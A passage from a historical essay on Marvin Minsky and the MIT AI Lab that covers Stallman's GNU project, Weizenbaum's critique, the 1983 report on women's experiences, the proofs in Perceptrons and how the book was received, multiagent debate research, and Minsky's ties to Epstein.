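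| How Stallman kept up | He read Symbolics' documentation and wrote compatible features | He also read its code, and his work made no difference to the company |

Neither man was neutral, since Stallman wrote during the dispute and Weinreb was defending his own company. But they agree that MIT could use Symbolics' new software but not pass it on to LMI, and a Symbolics message quoted in *Gems from really old lisp mailing lists* confirms it. Weinreb thought it unsurprising that a company would not give its work to a competitor, while Stallman saw the restriction as a betrayal.

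Weinreb's figure of five departures counts only the founders of Symbolics, and he mentions a master's thesis that puts the number of hackers who joined at 14. Even those five included Knight and David Moon, and losing them would almost certainly have hurt a small group that maintained its own hardware and software. Weinreb also wrote that Steele and Moon created Emacs and that Stallman took it over later. Moon broadly agreed, but added in a comment preserved in *On the Origin of Emacs in 1976* that Stallman had "greatly improved" it.

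Stallman decided he could not rebuild the old community at MIT. In 1983 he announced GNU, a complete replacement for the Unix operating system that anyone could use, change and share, and hoped that through it "maybe the old spirit of the AI lab will live again". ITS had relied on trust, but a program for the whole world needed rules that strangers would follow, so he had to change the lab's practice in order to spread it. The GNU General Public License, which he published in 1989, lets anyone modify and distribute a program but requires them to pass on the source code under the same terms.

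Minsky has no part in Stallman's 1983 account, in which Stallman says that an administrator hired him and the hackers taught him, and complains that the lab's management "made no effort to rally us" when the hackers left. Minsky had protected the culture that Stallman wanted to revive, but the GNU Project was Stallman's own response to losing it.

### Weizenbaum's objections

Joseph Weizenbaum thought the hackers' way of life was unhealthy. He had fled Nazi Germany with his family as a teenager, and he came to MIT in 1963, where he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. It looked for a keyword in what the user had typed and applied a rule attached to it. One rule could turn "I am" plus any words into "How long have you been" plus the same words. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist. Users confided in it, and Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary asked him to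 leave the room while she talked to it.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum described compulsive programmers who sat at their terminals for twenty or thirty hours at a time. He argued that, unlike professionals, who use the computer to solve a problem, they used the problem as an excuse to be at the computer. He compared them to gamblers. When a program failed, he wrote, they added another patch without asking whether they understood what they were trying to do, and ended up with a program nobody could explain. In 1982 he told a reporter that the computer was "particularly seductive" because it responds immediately and is under the user's control.

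According to Levy's *Hackers*, several people on the ninth floor thought Weizenbaum was describing them, and Greenblatt complained to him. Weizenbaum said he had drawn partly on his own experience. His description fits the long nights at the lab well enough, but it leaves out how much of the hackers' work, including ITS and Emacs, other people used. His point about patches is stronger, though Sussman's HACKER diagnosed its bugs before patching them.

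Weizenbaum's larger objection was to the ambitions of AI. Uenuma (2026), in *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, traces Weizenbaum's break with the field to Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who wanted to use programs like ELIZA for treatment. Weizenbaum held that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them. He believed that therapists and judges need to understand people, and that this understanding comes from living a human life. He also opposed the Vietnam War and MIT's military research, and he warned that governments would use speech recognition to monitor telephone calls.

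McCarthy, by then long settled at Stanford, gave the best-known reply from Minsky's side. He called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and wrote that a computer psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people. McCarthy judged a use of computers by its results, while Weizenbaum thought that some uses wronged people even if the results were good. McCarthy also called the book's warning about telephone surveillance baseless, but later events favoured Weizenbaum. Winston wrote that Minsky "had no patience" with people who doubted that machines could match human intelligence, but Weizenbaum's main objection would apply even if they could.

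Recent research offers a new account of how Weizenbaum came to his views. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he built *ELIZA* as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines. Berry, Ciston and colleagues, who found the original code in MIT's archives in 2021, make a fuller case in *Inventing ELIZA* (2026). They argue that the program was much more sophisticated than its reputation as a simple trick, and that its design helped to inspire his later criticism. If they are right, that criticism drew on his years of work on the program as well as his surprise at its users, though he himself stressed the surprise.

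In November 2026 Michael Hiltzik discussed a new book on Weizenbaum in the *Los Angeles Times*. The summary in MIT News' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966* credits the book to Janet Murray. The book is probably *Inventing ELIZA*, since Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* credits Murray with its foreword and lists eight other people as its authors. Weizenbaum might have disliked his current reputation as an early opponent of AI. Korducki quotes him as telling friends, "I'm not an AI critic. I'm a critic of society."

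### An egalitarian utopia?

In his 2016 obituary, Winston called Minsky's laboratory "an egalitarian utopia". He wrote that Minsky did not even seem to notice people's looks, gender, age or rank, and cared only about their ideas and what they could do. Women who worked at MIT while Winston was director described something very different in *Barriers to Equality in Academia* (1983).

Nineteen graduate students and research staff from the AI Lab and the Laboratory for Computer Science (formerly Project MAC) prepared the list of incidents behind the report. The group included every woman in residence as a computer science graduate student in 1981, and asked to be cited collectively as MIT Computer Science Female Graduate Students and Research Staff. They began meeting weekly in autumn 1981 and wrote down incidents and remarks from their own experience, changing details to hide who was involved.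 In April 1982 they gave the list to the faculty, who discussed it at two meetings. In May they met Winston and other senior staff, circulated a revised version throughout both laboratories and held an open meeting. The full report followed in February 1983.

The women concluded that constant small slights could do at least as much damage as open discrimination. They reported that men ignored their questions and then answered the same questions from other men. One man repeatedly pushed a woman away from a machine their group shared. Someone used a picture of a nude woman to show off the graphics system, and male students sent obscene messages through the computers. A faculty member said he disliked supervising women because he could not stand it when they cried.

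Minsky and the hackers had hired and taught people informally, and women had less access to that teaching. When women asked men for technical help, the men often asked them out, and some women stopped asking for help. Other men did the task for them without explaining it. Colleagues took an aggressive style of argument as a sign of competence, but criticised women who adopted it. A rule of "whoever you are" did not help people whose colleagues doubted their ability before they had shown it.

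In autumn 1981, 13 of the 149 computer science graduate students were women, or 8.7%, the lowest share in any of the department's six areas. The report's enrolment figures for 1973 to 1982 are less damning, since computer science had a higher percentage of women than the rest of the department in every year except 1974 and 1981. But the number of women grew more slowly in computer science, where it nearly tripled, than in the rest of the department, where it rose from 5 to 48.

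Peter Elias, the department's associate head for computer science, wrote that he was "surprised and dismayed". He urged colleagues not to dismiss the complaints as oversensitivity, noting that more of them came from computer science than from the rest of the department. David Reed, a professor, admitted that he had once sent a message over the system in language that now embarrassed him. A group of men began meeting to discuss their own behaviour. Other men accused the women of "publicly airing dirty linen", and in a few cases the harassment increased. After secretaries pointed out that some items on the first list demeaned them, the women removed those items.

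The report is better evidence about the laboratories than Winston's tribute, because many women contributed to it and described recent events. It is not evidence about Minsky's own conduct, because he had given up the directorship ten years earlier, the incidents are anonymous and come from two laboratories, and the women wrote that most of the problems were not specific to MIT. Winston may have been right that Minsky did not care about a student's gender, but students also depended on their colleagues, and Winston had met the women who described how those colleagues treated them.

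## How has Minsky's legacy been judged since his death in 2016?

Minsky died in Boston on 24 January 2016, at 88. Nearly everyone who wrote about him at length in the following weeks had been his friend, colleague or student. They all thought he was important, but for quite different reasons.

### The tributes

Many people at first doubted that computers could be intelligent, and Winston thought that AI "might have foundered" without Minsky's "determined advocacy". He singled out Minsky's 1961 paper "Steps toward Artificial Intelligence", which he described as a call to arms for a generation of researchers. It is hard to test whether AI needed Minsky's advocacy, but McCarthy at Stanford and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon were making much the same case for AI, and ARPA paid for work at all three universities. AI would probably have survived without Minsky, though perhaps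 not at MIT.

Other writers valued the example of Minsky's own thinking. Levy (2016), in *Marvin Minsky's Marvelous Meat Machine*, called him "a guiding light for what intellect itself could do". Wolfram (2016), who created the software Mathematica and had known Minsky for more than thirty years, recalled in *Farewell, Marvin Minsky (1927–2016)* that he once rang him about spots on some house plants. Minsky talked at length about tiny robots that could chase mealybugs away. When Wolfram asked again what to do about the plants, Minsky suggested talking to his wife. Wolfram found the ideas in *The Society of Mind* "often good, but sometimes not", and thought that readers really needed Minsky there to explain them, which would mean that some of his influence could not outlast him.

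MIT News' *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88* quotes MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, as saying that without Minsky MIT would have had no Media Lab, no CSAIL (the AI Lab's successor) and no "generations of his extraordinarily creative students and protégés". Greenspun, who had known Minsky since 1979, named several of them, including Blum, Moses, Sussman and Ivan Sutherland, the inventor of interactive computer-aided design. He concluded that Minsky had strongly influenced virtually everyone in American computer science, either directly or through a student. By that measure, many professors of Minsky's generation would have a vast influence. Greenspun's firsthand memories are more convincing. He recalled that Minsky gave formal talks by picking from a stack of notes more or less at random, with unsatisfying results, and was at his best with one or two people.

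The mathematician Martin Davis, who had been at school with Minsky, gave a cooler verdict a year later. He told Yaffe (2017), in *Lives*, that given the technology of the time, MIT's programs typically could not do what AI's supporters "saw in their mind's eye". Davis compared Minsky to Moses, who saw the promised land but never entered it. By then the most promising approach to AI was neural networks, which Minsky had given up in the 1950s and publicly criticised in the 1960s.

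### What *Perceptrons* proved

Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory presented his perceptron, funded by the US Navy, to the press in 1958. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt and Minsky had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and they argued at conferences for several years. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert set out to establish mathematically what such machines could do.

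The best-known limitation concerns exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and gives 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ. For the unit to compute exclusive-or, its weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions.

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
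| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ exceeds θ. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

Neural network researchers knew this long before 1969. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example in a 1961 review, in the same journal volume as Minsky's "Steps". Researchers also knew the remedy, which is to add a hidden unit between the inputs and the output. For example, suppose both inputs have a weight of 1 and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. When both inputs are 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays off, as exclusive-or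 requires.

Minsky and Papert's new results were about a larger machine. It had a layer of fixed detectors, each of which examined part of a picture, and a single threshold unit that combined their weighted outputs. Some tasks were surprisingly easy for it. For example, it can tell whether a figure is convex using detectors that each examine only three points. But to tell whether the number of black points is odd or even, it needs at least one detector that examines the whole picture.

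They also proved that the machine cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece if each detector covers only a small area. Their proof resembles the argument about exclusive-or. It uses a figure in two pieces, so long that no detector covers both ends. A small change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again. Because no detector covers both changes, their effects on the total add up. Each change alone must raise the total above the threshold, so the two together raise it further, and the machine wrongly accepts the last figure as connected.

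Minsky and Papert also objected to the way Rosenblatt's followers used his convergence theorem, which guarantees that a perceptron will eventually learn any task for which suitable weights exist. They noted that trying every possible setting would also eventually find those weights. The important question was how long learning took, and for some geometric tasks that time grew faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

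None of these theorems ruled out networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Such networks can compute any logical function, but in 1969 nobody had a dependable way to train them. Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about these larger networks, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. It proved wrong in the 1980s, when researchers popularised back-propagation, a method that works backwards from an error to calculate how to adjust the weights in every layer.

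Rosenblatt's colleague David Block had seen the weakness at once. In a 1970 review, he complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". He added that people are no better than perceptrons at these tasks, since nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This was a good defense of perceptrons as a model of human perception, but a weaker defense of them as useful machines, because an ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

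### Did the book stop the research?

Two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to train networks with several adjustable layers, failed, and by about 1966 was having more success with adaptive antennas. Its training rule for single units later became standard in modems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran out of money around the same time. It hired Bertram Raphael, one of Minsky's former students, to teach its members Lisp, and began building a mobile robot called Shakey.

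The third group was Rosenblatt's. Marvin Denicoff, who helped run the Navy's research funding, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book appeared. The Navy's research office typically gave grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give millions, and ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt also lost money for reasons unrelated to Minsky. The Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 military budget restricted the Pentagon to research of direct military use, and a Cornell colleague blamed it for the collapse of Rosenblatt's grants. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

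These dates do not entirely clear Minsky and Papert. Minsky had been making the same criticisms in print and at conferences since about 1960, and researchers whom Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the criticisms had an effect by the mid-1960s. Charles Rosen, who led the SRI group, said that it took up to two years to sell the robot to ARPA, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew his group's background. Stephen Grossberg, one of the few who worked on neural networks through the 1970s, accused Minsky and Papert of "political hostility" while he was a professor at MIT.

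Minsky himself told the *New Yorker* in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too good, because he and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do.

In *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, Berkeley (1997) thinks later writers exaggerated the feud. He notes that symbolic programs such as Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in simple English, were producing more impressive results at the time. He also argues that Minsky was still working on neural network theory in 1972, but the proof Berkeley cites probably comes from a reprint of Minsky's 1967 textbook.

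Olazaran's interviews are the best evidence, but he recorded them some twenty years later, when neural networks were back in fashion and the people he interviewed had reputations to defend. He also started from the view that technical merit alone never settles a scientific dispute. Yet his own material shows that the technical problems were real, since Widrow and the SRI group both wanted to train deeper networks and could not. *Perceptrons* did not start the decline in neural network research, but it probably prolonged it by giving sponsors and students a respectable reason to turn to other work, though nobody has identified a grant application that an agency refused because of the book.

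### The authors' replies

In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research in *Perceptrons* and that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money being wasted on neural networks. But he denied that they had tried to kill the subject, saying that more than half the book was about things perceptrons could do. He blamed the book's reception on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism to explain all intelligence, which led them to treat a finding about one kind of network as a judgement on every kind.

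Papert was also unimpressed by the revival. One of its showpieces was a small network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 rounds of training. He warned that such results came from toy problems and that networks "scale very badly". The warning was reasonable in 1988, but networks improved greatly as researchers made them larger and gave them more data.

Another of his arguments counts against him. He argued that the revival owed little to new technology, since its experiments "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If so, and if more researchers had kept trying, they might have learned to train deeper networks a decade earlier. Useful systems would still have had to wait for much faster computers.

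Minsky's tone about the book softened over time. At a 1988 conference he reportedly regretted its chilling effect, and Wolfram recalled Minsky's chagrin that people had taken it as a verdict on every kind of neural network. But he never became enthusiastic about the research that followed. A few months before his death he complained that AI had grown very little in ten years and that big companies were merely trying to improve systems that weren't very good. Popular Science's *The Legacy Of Marvin Minsky, Who Helped Found Artificial Intelligence* largely agreed but noted that the networks at Google and Facebook were larger, more complex versions of the one he had built in the 1950s.

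Neural networks now underlie the strongest AI systems. This shows that Minsky and Papert guessed wrong about larger networks, and that the lab was wrong to expect that researchers would have to write most of a machine's knowledge by hand. Minsky and Papert's theorems remain true of the machines they studied. Some of what the lab built did not depend on its theory of intelligence. A calculus program that one of Minsky's students wrote in 1961 led to MIT's algebra system Macsyma, and Wolfram says that using Macsyma in the 1970s started the work that became Mathematica.

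In *Foreword*, written for a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) considers whether the book killed neural network research to be "the wrong question". He asks instead what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network researchers, then and now, have missed. One possible answer is their insistence on asking which tasks a machine can learn, and with what resources, before celebrating that it learns at all.

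### Societies of models

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* has found new readers among people who work with language models. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), most of them at MIT, cited it as an inspiration for *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had three copies of a chatbot answer the same question separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to reconsider. On sums with six two-digit numbers, one copy was right 67% of the time and the debating copies about 82%. A majority vote without debate reached only 69%, so most of the gain came from the exchange of answers.

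In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues looked for something similar inside single models. They found that models trained to reason at length question themselves, change perspective and reconcile conflicting views more than ordinary chatbots. When they strengthened a pattern of one small model's internal activity linked to conversational surprise, its accuracy on a number puzzle rose from about 27% to about 55%.

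Debating chatbots have little in common with Minsky's agents except the name. Agents such as Builder and Wrecker cannot exchange arguments, whereas each of Du's copies is a complete language model that can do the whole task and read the others' reasoning. The work on single models is closer to Minsky's idea because it concerns conflict within one system, but the voices it describes are still articulate. Neither experiment tests how intelligence could come from unintelligent parts, which is what Minsky wanted to explain.

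### The Epstein affair

In 2019 Minsky's connection with the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein changed his public standing. The law firm Goodwin Procter reviewed Epstein's dealings with the university for MIT and reported in January 2020 that Epstein had given MIT $850,000 between 2002 and 2017. The first gift was a $100,000 grant for Minsky's research in 2002, four years before Epstein's first arrest. Minsky received no more research grants from Epstein, but he organised two academic symposia on Epstein's private island, one in 2002 and one in 2011, when Epstein was already a registered sex offender.

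In testimony that became public in August 2019, Virginia Giuffre, one of Epstein's accusers, said she had been sent to have sex with Minsky. His widow, Gloria Rudisch, denied this.

Stallman defended Minsky the following month on a CSAIL mailing list. He objected to the term "sexual assault" and argued that the most plausible scenario was that Giuffre had presented herself to Minsky as willing. After the messages leaked and caused an outcry, Stallman resigned from MIT and as president of the Free Software Foundation, which he had founded to support GNU. He rejoined the foundation's board in 2021.
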